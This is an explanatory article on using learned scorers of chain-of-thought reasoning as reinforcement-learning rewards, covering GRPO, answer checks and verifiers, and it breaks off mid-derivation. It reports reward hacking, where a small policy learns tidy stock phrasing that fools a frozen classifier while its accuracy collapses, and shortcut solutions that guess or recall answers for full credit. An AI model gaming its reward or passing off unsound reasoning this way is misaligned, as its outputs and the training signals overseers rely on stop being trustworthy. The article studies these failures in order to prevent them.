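# Learned discriminators that score chain-of-thought reasoning as a reward, and how they can be gamed

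## How a model that scores reasoning becomes a reward

A learned discriminator of reasoning is a model that reads a language model's solution, including the steps that lead to the answer, and outputs a numerical score for how good the solution looks. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions. They also use them as a reward when training the language model. The language model attempts problems, the discriminator scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers hope this improves the model's reasoning, but the model may only learn to write solutions that score highly.

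These steps form a chain of thought, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. With eight worked examples in its prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM reached the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems used in much of the early work in this field. Newer models write out the steps without examples, and a single solution can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

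### Scoring a group of solutions

Reinforcement learning treats the language model in training as a policy, a rule that gives every possible next token a probability. The policy writes a solution, and a reward function assigns it a number. Training then updates the model's weights to make the tokens in high-reward solutions more likely and those in low-reward solutions less likely, without needing example solutions to copy.

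"Well-rewarded" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem and uses the group's own average as the baseline. Solution i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

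A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and every token in that solution gets a push of this size, upwards if A_i is positive and downwards if it is negative. A KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from, holds the policy back from drifting too far.

Suppose the policy writes a group of four solutions to this problem from GSM8K: someone goes out three times a day and changes face masks twice each time, so how many masks do they use in two days? The answer is 12. The first solution is sound. The second reaches 12 through the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports this line from a real model's output. The third solution forgets the second day, and the fourth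 adds where it should multiply. An answer check, a program that compares the final answer with the known one, gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. The discriminator scores in the table are invented for illustration.

| Solution | Answer check | Advantage | Discriminator score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, answers 12 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.47 |
| Nonsensical step, answers 12 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.29 |
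| Forgets a day, answers 6 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −0.59 |
| Adds 3 and 2, answers 10 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.0 | −1.18 |

With the answer check as the reward, GRPO reinforces the nonsensical solution exactly as much as the sound one. The discriminator gives these two solutions different scores, and does the same for the two that failed. But the benefit depends on the scores being right. If the discriminator had given the nonsensical solution 0.95, GRPO would have reinforced it more than the sound one.

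### What an answer check leaves out

Checking the final answer is nonetheless the obvious place to start, and it works well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on rewards for reaching a correct final answer (or, for code, passing a set of tests) and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward constrained what the reasoning said. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model's pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single sampled attempt, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

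But the check needs a known answer, which an essay, for example, doesn't have. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), gives this as a main reason for learning a scorer instead, because a learned model can score solutions to new questions and work in fields where reference answers are expensive or do not exist.

Answer checks also give a sparse reward, which is one score for a whole solution, whereas a dense reward scores every step or token. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at the seventh step, the check lowers the probability of the six good steps along with the rest. Often the check gives no signal at all, because when every solution in a group is right, or every one is wrong, the scores don't vary and all the advantages are zero. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G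 + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the policy solves the problem and G is the number of solutions in the group. For a hard problem with p = 0.01 and the 16 samples per question that DeepSeek used for R1, this probability is 85%, so most of the computation spent on the problem produces no training signal.

GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes. In a group with n⁺ correct and n⁻ wrong solutions, each correct one gets an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺), so a single correct solution among sixteen gets +3.87, while each of the fifteen wrong ones gets −0.26. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a lucky guess gets the same advantage.

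That brings up the limitation that matters most here, which is that the check ignores the reasoning. How much damage this does is a matter of dispute. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions an answer check favours sound reasoning anyway. Let α be the chance that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the chance that an unsound one does, and c the share of solutions that are sound. In a large group the mean reward is cα + (1 − c)β. Subtracting that mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the expected advantages:

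sound: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ  
unsound: −c(α − β)/σ

So as long as α exceeds β, sound solutions gain on average and unsound ones lose. The effect depends heavily on the gap between α and β. With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the expected advantages are +1.18 for sound solutions and −0.51 for unsound ones. If guessing succeeds often enough to raise β to 0.8, they shrink to +0.19 and −0.08. The theorem only describes averages, and an unsound solution that reaches the right answer still gets the full bonus.

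Wen and colleagues found some evidence that rewarding right answers also favors correct reasoning on average. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a right answer and correct reasoning, and a smaller language model judged the reasoning. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on answer checks beat its base model at every K up to 1,024.

### How often right answers come from invalid methods

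*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study from Alibaba, gives the most detailed measurement of the gap between a right answer and sound reasoning. Ren, Zhai and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest-level and frontier-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for solutions that used guessing, recall, enumeration or numerical search in place of the step the problem was meant to test. In one, a model that had got stuck on the shape of a hanging elastic rope wrote that it recalled the curve was a parabola, added two lines of justification, and got full credit.

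Three language models judged each solution by majority vote, without access to the reference answer. When one of the three had written the solution, only the other two judged it, and both had to agree. To calibrate the panel, doctoral-level experts labelled 300 solutions by hand. The panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean.

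GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models, took shortcuts to reach 44.1% of its answers that counted as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, at 8.2%. Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. Among all solutions, correct or not, the panel flagged 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Ren and colleagues read their figures as lower bounds because the panel misses more shortcuts than it falsely flags. That seems fair for the pooled numbers but less certain for the models with the lowest rates, where false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged solutions.

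Ren and colleagues' category of shortcuts also includes some sound reasoning, so a count of only bad arguments would be lower. In one of their examples, a model had to split a 32-digit number into six consecutive primes. It estimated roughly how large the primes must be, then tried nearby primes until a product matched. The match proves the answer correct, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Ren and colleagues still count the method as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

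How easy the answer is to guess seems to matter as much as how difficult the problem is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found almost no mismatch between answer and reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems where wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right number. When the same study asked models which of two responses people preferred, a correct label often came with a flawed critique, at rates from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. With only two options, random guessing is right half the time, so β is high in Wen and colleagues' terms.

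None of this shows that answer checks cause the shortcuts. Ren and colleagues conjecture that they do, reasoning that guessing and then verifying always earns more reward than giving up, but they ran no training experiment. One of their findings makes the conjecture plausible. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max, shortcut solutions ended in right answers more often than clean ones did, which suggests that an answer check could reward these models more for a shortcut than for an honest attempt. The finding doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' assumption, because the clean solutions include honest derivations that failed.

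### Training a discriminator on right and wrong answers

A discriminator is meant to give a score that takes the reasoning into account. The standard method comes from OpenAI, where Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a language model on the training problems in GSM8K, a dataset introduced in the same paper. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and gave each solution a correctness label, based only on whether its final answer was right. Finally, they trained a second language model, called a verifier, to predict that label from the problem and the text of the solution.

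The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy. For a solution with label y (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and predicted score r between 0 and 1, the loss is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the discriminator can't distinguish between a set of solutions, and a fraction q of them reach the correct answer. If it gives them all the score r, their average loss is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r), which is smallest at r = q. The ideal score is therefore the probability of a correct answer given the text.

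A finished solution contains its final answer, which is either right or wrong, so q would always be 1 or 0 for a discriminator that could work out every answer itself. A perfect discriminator of finished solutions would therefore only check the answer, without needing an answer key, and would give the "2 days in a day" solution full marks. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and that the labels mark them as good. From here on, a false positive is any wrong or unsound reasoning that the discriminator scores as good, including some that it learns to accept from the labels.

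Real discriminators are more useful than this suggests because they are imperfect. Uesato and colleagues trained one on labels marking whether the final answer was correct, then compared its predictions at each step with human judgements of whether the reasoning so far was correct. Its predictions matched the human judgements 85% of the time, but matched the labels only 77% of the time. The researchers think the model learns to recognise good steps because that is easier than computing the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

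Better labels help too. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained a better discriminator by labeling whole solutions with a strong scorer of individual steps than by labeling them from their final answers, since the step scorer could mark down solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues improved their verifier by training it to make a prediction after every token instead of once at the end. A half-finished solution has no final answer yet, so the prediction has to rest on the reasoning.

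Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well with a much larger model writing the solutions, and took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics. Those heuristics may be good enough for ordinary solutions, but a policy stops writing ordinary solutions as it trains.

### Training a discriminator on who wrote the text

A discriminator can also learn from a source label, which records who wrote a text: an expert or the policy. This is the design of the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed for data such as images. A generator produces samples. A discriminator D reads a sample x and outputs the probability D(x) that it came from the real data. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Formally, the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises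 the same quantity:

average of log D(x) over reference samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

With its sign flipped, this is binary cross-entropy again, now with source labels. The same calculation as before gives the ideal discriminator. If p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference source produces x, and p_gen(x) the probability that the generator does, then

D*(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_gen(x))

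A solution scores 0.8 if experts write it four times as often as the policy does. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if the generator and discriminator both have unlimited capacity, the game has a single optimum, where the generator reproduces the reference distribution. At that optimum, D* equals one half for every x, and a discriminator shown equal numbers of reference and generated samples is right 50% of the time.

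In practice, training alternates between the two models, with one or more discriminator updates for each generator update. The proof doesn't cover this procedure with real networks, and as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, training can cycle or collapse onto a few kinds of output. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, but a language model outputs discrete tokens, so the systems here use the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning.

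How long the reward stays useful depends on the choice of label. Source labels lose their signal once the policy imitates well. Every text then scores about one half, so the rewards in each group are nearly equal and GRPO amplifies only noise. This is success if imitation was the only goal. But a policy may copy an expert's layout and tone closely enough to defeat a discriminator of limited ability while still getting problems wrong, and source labels don't record which answers were wrong. Correctness labels keep their signal as long as both right and wrong solutions occur, even if the wrong ones look expert. But training the discriminator on correctness labels requires an answer key, while source labels require only a set of expert solutions.

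### From choosing text to rewarding it

Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier for best-of-n selection, sampling n solutions to each test problem and keeping the one with the highest score. With n = 100, this improved accuracy about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have. Accuracy kept rising up to about 400 samples and then started to fall. They attributed the decline to a wide enough search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The policy was never trained on the verifier's scores, so training had not rewarded it for producing such solutions.

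Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, trained a discriminator to score a solution one step at a time. To get labels without human annotators, they sampled solutions with wrong answers, aligned each with a correct reference solution, and located the first step whose intermediate result differed. They replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, which pushes the score of the correct step above that of the incorrect one by at least a fixed amount. At each point in a new solution, the language model, whose weights stay fixed, proposes several next steps, and the system keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of the model's log-probability and the discriminator's score. On GSM8K this raised the accuracy of a small model, FLAN-T5-Large, from 26.9% to 34.3%, while a verifier of the same size choosing among complete solutions reached 20.5%. Human raters found errors in 5.0% of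 GRACE's solutions, against 9.0% when the model took its most probable token each time.

Uesato and colleagues had already trained a policy on the discriminator's scores. In each round they sampled 96 solutions per problem, kept the one the discriminator scored highest, and fine-tuned the policy on the selected solutions. They compared this with fine-tuning on every solution whose answer was right. Both methods started from the same prompted model and used a discriminator to choose the final output. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a reasoning error was 12.4% after training on answers and 5.5% after training on the discriminator's choices. The human ratings behind these figures were noisy, and the 12.4% figure could range from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on whether both raters or only one had to object. Still, the result is evidence that a learned score can improve reasoning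 where an answer check does not.

GRPO also began with a learned reward. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward came from a model trained on correctness labels. DeepSeek also tried retraining that model on the policy's latest solutions, mixed with 10% older data, because an old reward model might not be adequate once the policy had changed. A year later, for R1, DeepSeek stopped using learned rewards for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them took a lot of compute.

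Reward hacking is when the policy's reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stagnates or falls. With a discriminator as the reward, this happens when the policy produces false positives, meaning poor reasoning that the discriminator scores highly, and training makes it produce more of them.

Developers who use a discriminator as a reward have to decide whether to update it as the policy changes. They can keep it frozen, though in one experiment that did this, the policy collapsed. Or they can co-train the two models, updating each in turn on the other's latest output, as in OpenAI's prover-verifier game and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner.

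## A frozen correctness classifier as the only reward

The policy that collapsed was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained it for a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, with about $265 of computing. A student report on one small model is normally weak evidence, but the comparison here is unusually direct because they used the same discriminator first to select solutions and then to reward them, on a task where a program can count the right answers exactly.

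The task is Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model gets three or four whole numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target, using each number exactly once. For example, 97, 11 and 46 can make 62 as 97 − 46 + 11. The answer check evaluates the expression and returns 1 if it is right, 0.1 if it is readable but wrong, and 0 if there is no readable answer.

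Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that someone else had fine-tuned on worked Countdown solutions. They trained it for 100 steps with the answer check as the reward. Their algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), is closely related to GRPO. It subtracts the average reward of the other solutions in the group from each solution's reward, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On a test of 50 problems, pass@1 rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. They derived the classifier from this answer-trained model.

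### Reading correctness from activations

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Yeung and Ramaswamy recorded the activations in layer 16 at the marker that closes the reasoning, just before the model writes its answer. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer will be correct. The classifier's only input is these activations, so it depends on what the language model has computed about the solution's words rather than on the words themselves.

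They measured the classifier by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 406 problems that the model had not trained on, the AUROC was 0.98. The same kind of classifier reached 0.90 on the starting checkpoint, so training on answers alone had made correctness easier to detect. The AUROC was 0.97 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also accurately predicted the correctness of intermediate answers from the activations of reasoning models, so this part of the result is not limited to one tiny network.

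The score also changed with the answer itself. In 490 of the test solutions, the model wrote a correct expression and then replaced it with an incorrect one. A version of the classifier fitted to the start of each answer scored the correct expressions 0.86 on average and their incorrect replacements 0.15.

The classifier worked very well for selecting solutions. Accuracy on the 406 problems, measured by the answer check, rose from 54.9% with the first sample to 67.0% with the highest-scoring of 16. Sampling until a solution scored at least 0.95 did about as well (67.5%) and needed only 6.3 samples on average. When the system answered only the half of the problems where the classifier was most confident, 98% of its answers were right.

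### Training on the score

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the classifier's score the entire reward. They ran another 100 steps of RLOO with the same settings, once from the answer-trained model and once from the starting checkpoint. The classifier's weights stayed fixed, and the answer check ran but did not affect training.

| Step | Score, from answer-trained model | Logged accuracy | Score, from starting checkpoint | Logged accuracy |
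|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The run from the answer-trained model changed little for about 30 steps, then its score climbed steeply and its accuracy fell. In the run from the starting checkpoint, accuracy began falling at once and was down by more than a third by step 20. Accuracy did not rise noticeably before falling in either run. A developer without an answer check would have seen only the score columns, which look like successful training.

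The accuracy in this table comes from the training log, which probably averages the answer check's rewards, including the 0.1 for a readable wrong answer. If every wrong answer in the second run earned that 0.1, the final average of 0.166 would mean that 7.3% of answers were right. Yeung and Ramaswamy found the same 7.3% when they tested the finished model separately and counted only the first expression in each solution. By this measure, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the run from the answer-trained model and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the run from the starting checkpoint. The drops of 25 and 22 points in their abstract mix the two measures. The same 100 steps with the answer check as the reward had raised the starting checkpoint's accuracy from 29.0% to 55.0%.

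A KL penalty was in force throughout, with a small coefficient of 0.001, and it didn't prevent the collapse.

### What the policy learned to write

The solutions from the second run look orderly. They open with a promise to analyse the problem step by step, and they number their points. But given 62, 58, 89 and 68 and the target 25, the policy answered

((62 - 58) * (89 - 68))

which equals 84. With a plus sign in the middle it would have been right.

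To measure the change in style, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of stock phrasing each solution contained, over 8,000 solutions per model. The kinds included "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and words of verification like "this works". In the answer-trained model, 15% of solutions contained at least three kinds, and the count's correlation with correctness was 0.32. After the second run, every solution contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. The second run began from the earlier checkpoint, so these figures don't describe one model before and after. Part of the drop in correlation is arithmetical, since phrases that appear everywhere can't separate right solutions from wrong ones. Still, the share of wrong solutions with at least three kinds went from 12.5% to 100%, which is hard to explain unless the reward favoured the phrasing.

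Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this to the classifier's training data, in which tidy writing and right answers tended to go together. The data had too few tidy wrong solutions and untidy right ones for the classifier to learn the difference, so it scored tidy solutions higher, and the policy learned to write as tidily as it could. They suggest training the classifier on solutions rewritten in neutral prose, but haven't tried it.

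This is plausible but probably incomplete. With a correlation of 0.32, a scorer that only counted the phrases would have an AUROC of roughly 0.7, far below the classifier's 0.98, so the classifier must have relied mostly on something else when scoring ordinary solutions. The obvious test would be to insert the phrases into wrong solutions and see how far the score rises, but Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report one.

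The classifier's weights were frozen, but it read activations from a copy of the policy that was refreshed with the latest weights every round. The policy could therefore have gained reward by changing how it represented the same text internally, as well as by writing different text. Scoring the final solutions with the original model's activations would show how much each contributed.

Yeung and Ramaswamy did find a hint of internal change. They pushed the activations in the direction that the classifier scores as "correct" and let the model continue writing. Before training on the score, this affected accuracy no more than pushes in random directions did. After the first run, accuracy was 8 points higher than with a random push, while pushing in another direction associated with correctness, which the reward had not targeted, had no effect. They conclude that training had turned a direction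 that only predicted correctness into one that partly controlled it. The evidence for this is thin, because with about a hundred solutions per condition, an 8-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the gap changed sign when the push was twice as strong.

### Selection puts less pressure on a flawed scorer

Best-of-16 used the same classifier, presumably with the same bias toward tidy writing, and still gained 12 points. The results differ because training can move further from what the policy already writes. If the policy produces a particular misleading solution once in a million attempts, best-of-16 can return it at most 16 times in a million. Training has no such limit because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. After 100 updates, a style that was once unusual can appear in every solution.

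Selection loses this protection as n grows, which is why the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained stopped helping beyond about 400 samples. Fabien Roger reported a similar pattern in a June 2024 post, *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*. Roger had weak language models write solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and trained classifiers on about 15,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions. He then used each classifier to select the highest-scoring of n solutions to problems outside its training set. As n increased, the share of right answers often rose and then fell. Roger plots curves for several combinations of models but gives no table of accuracies, and he describes the results as quick.

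The pattern also holds for stronger scorers. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) used verifiers to guide two 7-billion-parameter models as they searched for solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Guided search beat repeated sampling when there were few samples, but eventually fell behind it as the number of samples grew. This happened both with verifiers trained on final answers and with those trained on individual steps.

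Roger's other experiment shows how much room a weak classifier leaves for bad solutions. It replaced the weak classifier's score with

(1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score

where the strong score came from a classifier built on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a much better mathematical model. With a small ε, the selection mostly follows the weak classifier but picks the worse solution when two are nearly tied. Correctness dropped a long way before the weak score showed any noticeable decline. So among the solutions that the weak classifier rated close to the top, many were wrong, and a selector could move towards them at almost no cost in score.

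Roger warns against reading too much into this, because best-of-n leaves out the dynamics of real training and a selector built to choose bad reasoning is an artificial opponent. The policy in the Countdown runs had no built-in preference for wrong answers, but it still came to produce them because the reward depended only on the classifier's score and a tidy wrong solution was easier to produce than a right one.

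### Keeping the answer check in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried giving the classifier a smaller part in the training. In one variant, they multiplied its score by the answer check's result:

reward = classifier score × answer check

A correct solution with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9, and one with a score of 0.5 gets 0.5. A wrong solution gets at most 0.1, even with a perfect score, so the policy can't get a high reward without solving the problem.

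After 100 steps from the starting checkpoint, this policy showed no sign of collapse. Yeung and Ramaswamy compared it with the answer-trained model on 8,000 solutions, sixteen for each of 500 problems. Counting the first answer in each solution, its accuracy was 61.1%, against 58.3% for the answer-trained model. Counting the last answer, the figures were 61.7% and 60.7%. The first-answer gain looks highly significant if all 8,000 solutions are treated as independent, but solutions to the same problem are not. With one attempt per problem, p is about 0.18, so the gain could easily be chance. Yeung and Ramaswamy base their case for multiplication on stability, not accuracy.

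The cap's effect also depends on the algorithm. Suppose a group consists of two wrong solutions with classifier scores of 0.99 and 0.10. Their rewards are 0.099 and 0.010, so RLOO gives the first a small advantage of 0.089. GRPO would divide by the standard deviation and give them advantages of +1 and −1, so the policy would again train on the classifier alone in groups without a right answer. A check that returns exactly 0 for every wrong answer avoids this.

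In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a check of that kind with GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all its tests. A learned model that scores the reasoning adds between 0 and 1, but only for programs that pass. They trained this scorer on pairs of better and worse reasoning, which they made by having a larger model write out its reasoning for a problem and then either improve it or add subtle flaws. The trained coding model averaged 58.5% over several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when test results were the only reward and 50.4% before training.

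The scorer behind this gain was mediocre. On 219 hand-checked pairs from coding problems, the better of the two scorers that Fan and colleagues trained scored the sounder reasoning higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet a weak scorer applied only to working programs helped a 7-billion-parameter model, while a scorer with an AUROC of 0.98 ruined a small one when it was the whole reward, though the tasks and measures are too different for a strict comparison. When every program in a group passes, GRPO magnifies small differences in the learned score, and the policy can still learn to raise that score in ways unrelated to sound reasoning, although its programs must still work.

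In another variant, Yeung and Ramaswamy used the classifier only to choose which solutions to train on. The policy wrote eight solutions per problem, and they kept the four with the highest classifier scores and used the answer check to set their rewards. A wrong solution with a high classifier score can still be kept, but it then gets a low reward, and training makes it less likely as long as another solution in the group is right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) similarly filters solutions by the quality of their intermediate steps, using larger learned scorers.

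First-answer accuracy with this selection was 59.8%, which was 1.5 points higher than the answer-trained model's, but the gain was again not significant. The number of answers per solution changed more, falling from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as the policy learning to commit early. In related runs, however, their sampler cut off every training solution after its first answer. If it did so here too, the selection can't have directly favoured fewer answers, and the drop needs another explanation.

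They also propose using the classifier as a baseline, though they ran no experiment on it. The advantage of solution i would be

A_i = r_i − average classifier score of the other solutions in the group

where r_i is still the answer check's result. The subtracted number doesn't depend on solution i, so on average it doesn't alter the direction of the update. It can only make the update more or less noisy, and fooling the classifier earns the policy nothing. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) puts a related idea into practice, with a baseline predicted from the policy's own activations and learned during training. It needs only two solutions per problem.

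Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that, as a general rule, a classifier is safer the less it contributes to the policy's updates. Their results fit equally well with the explanation that training holds up when an answer check still decides whether a solution is good, as it did in every variant that held up. They argue that these variants matter most for tasks without a verifier, such as open-ended writing, but all three need a verifier.

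### A larger model and a fixed reader

Training on such scores went well in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. The company trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to deal with its own factual errors. When one classifier flagged a claim as probably false, the model could maintain, retract or correct it, and other classifiers scored the retraction or correction. No exact check was available. The classifiers had learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search.

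After 360 steps, the policy made 10% fewer false claims even without the flagging system. With flagging, in-text corrections, and best-of-32 selection, the reduction was 58%. The policy made 63.4 checkable claims per response, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Gemini graded these results too, so a policy that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would look more accurate than it was.

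This work took two precautions that the Countdown runs did not. The classifiers read the activations of the original Gemma model, which never changed, so the policy could raise its reward only through the text it wrote. The reward also multiplied the classifier's score by separate scores for legibility and staying on topic. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the desired behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evading the classifiers, but accept that longer training might change this. The model's size, the task and the classifiers also differed from those in the Countdown runs, so the comparison can't show which difference prevented a collapse.

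One collapse in a small model is enough to show that a high AUROC doesn't make a classifier safe to train on, but not to estimate how often such collapses happen. Yeung and Ramaswamy used the score as a training reward only at 0.5 billion parameters, with one algorithm and one kind of puzzle. At 1.5 billion, they repeated the training on right answers, the AUROC measurement and the selection experiments, where best-of-16 gained 8.6 points. They don't claim that the same stock phrases would fool a classifier on other tasks. A more capable policy might find a classifier's weaknesses sooner, but it would also gain less from exploiting them on puzzles it can solve.

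## Why training can amplify a fixed scorer's mistakes

Part of the failure in the Countdown runs follows from the training objective itself, so any fixed scorer that gives its highest scores to a few wrong solutions carries the same risk.

### The best policy under a fixed score

Let p0(x) be the probability that the starting policy writes solution x, r(x) the solution's score, and b the weight of the KL penalty. Training searches for the policy p that maximises

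Σ p(x)·r(x) − b·Σ p(x)·log[p(x)/p0(x)]

which is the average score minus the KL penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

r(x) − b·log[p(x)/p0(x)] − b + λ = 0

and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) ∝ p0(x)·exp(r(x)/b)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with p0 as the prior and exp(r(x)/b) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, a small b makes the score count as very strong evidence, however unreliable the scorer is.

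Suppose that 50% of the starting policy's solutions are correct and score 0.8, 10% are wrong but plausible and score 1.0, and 40% contain obvious errors and score 0.1. Multiplying each share by exp(r/b), where r is the score and b is the weight, and then rescaling the total to 100% gives the best policy for that weight.

| KL weight b | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Obvious errors | Average score |
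|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 61% | 15% | 24% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 35% | 2% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | under 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 92% | under 0.1% | 0.98 |

With a heavy penalty, most of the change comes from removing obvious errors, so training against the scorer helps somewhat. Once those errors are gone, the only way to raise the score further is to replace correct solutions with plausible wrong ones. The ratio of plausible wrong solutions to correct ones is 0.2·exp(0.2/b), which passes 1 at about b = 0.12 and keeps growing as b shrinks. The average score rises steadily down the table.

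Making the false positive rarer doesn't help much, because the exponential effect of its higher score outweighs its low starting probability. If the policy wrote the plausible wrong solution once in a million attempts instead of once in ten, that solution would still overtake the correct ones when the penalty weight b fell to about 0.015, which is only eight times weaker. At the Countdown runs' weight of 0.001, a score advantage of 0.02 multiplies a solution's relative probability at the optimum by about 485 million. A hundred training steps wouldn't produce that large a change, but a penalty this small would not hold the policy back.

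Testing the scorer on ordinary samples can easily miss the problem. If 1% of solutions in the example are instead plausible but wrong and 49% contain obvious errors, the scorer's AUROC is 0.98, the same as the Countdown classifier's. Yet at b = 0.02 the best policy is wrong 99.8% of the time. An average over ordinary samples weights each mistake by how often the starting policy makes it, while the best policy also weights it by exp(r/b).

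### When a checker only accepts or rejects

Training favors the plausible wrong solutions here because they score higher than the correct ones. A checker that returns only 1 or 0 instead gives every accepted solution the same factor, exp(1/b), so the ratio of false positives to correct solutions is the same at the optimum as it was at the start. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares this ideal to a filter that removes the rejected solutions and leaves the mix of accepted ones unchanged.

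Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and those steps can change the mix of correct and wrong responses. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when this does harm. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as answer checks and software tests. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. They model training as gradient flow, in which the policy's weights move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

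Let A be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are false positives. The share of correct responses is then C = A(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

dC/dt = (1 − q)·dA/dt − A·dq/dt

Under gradient flow the reward, A, never falls. Moya and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 states that training passes through a period of rising reward and falling correctness if and only if, at some moment,

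A·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dA/dt

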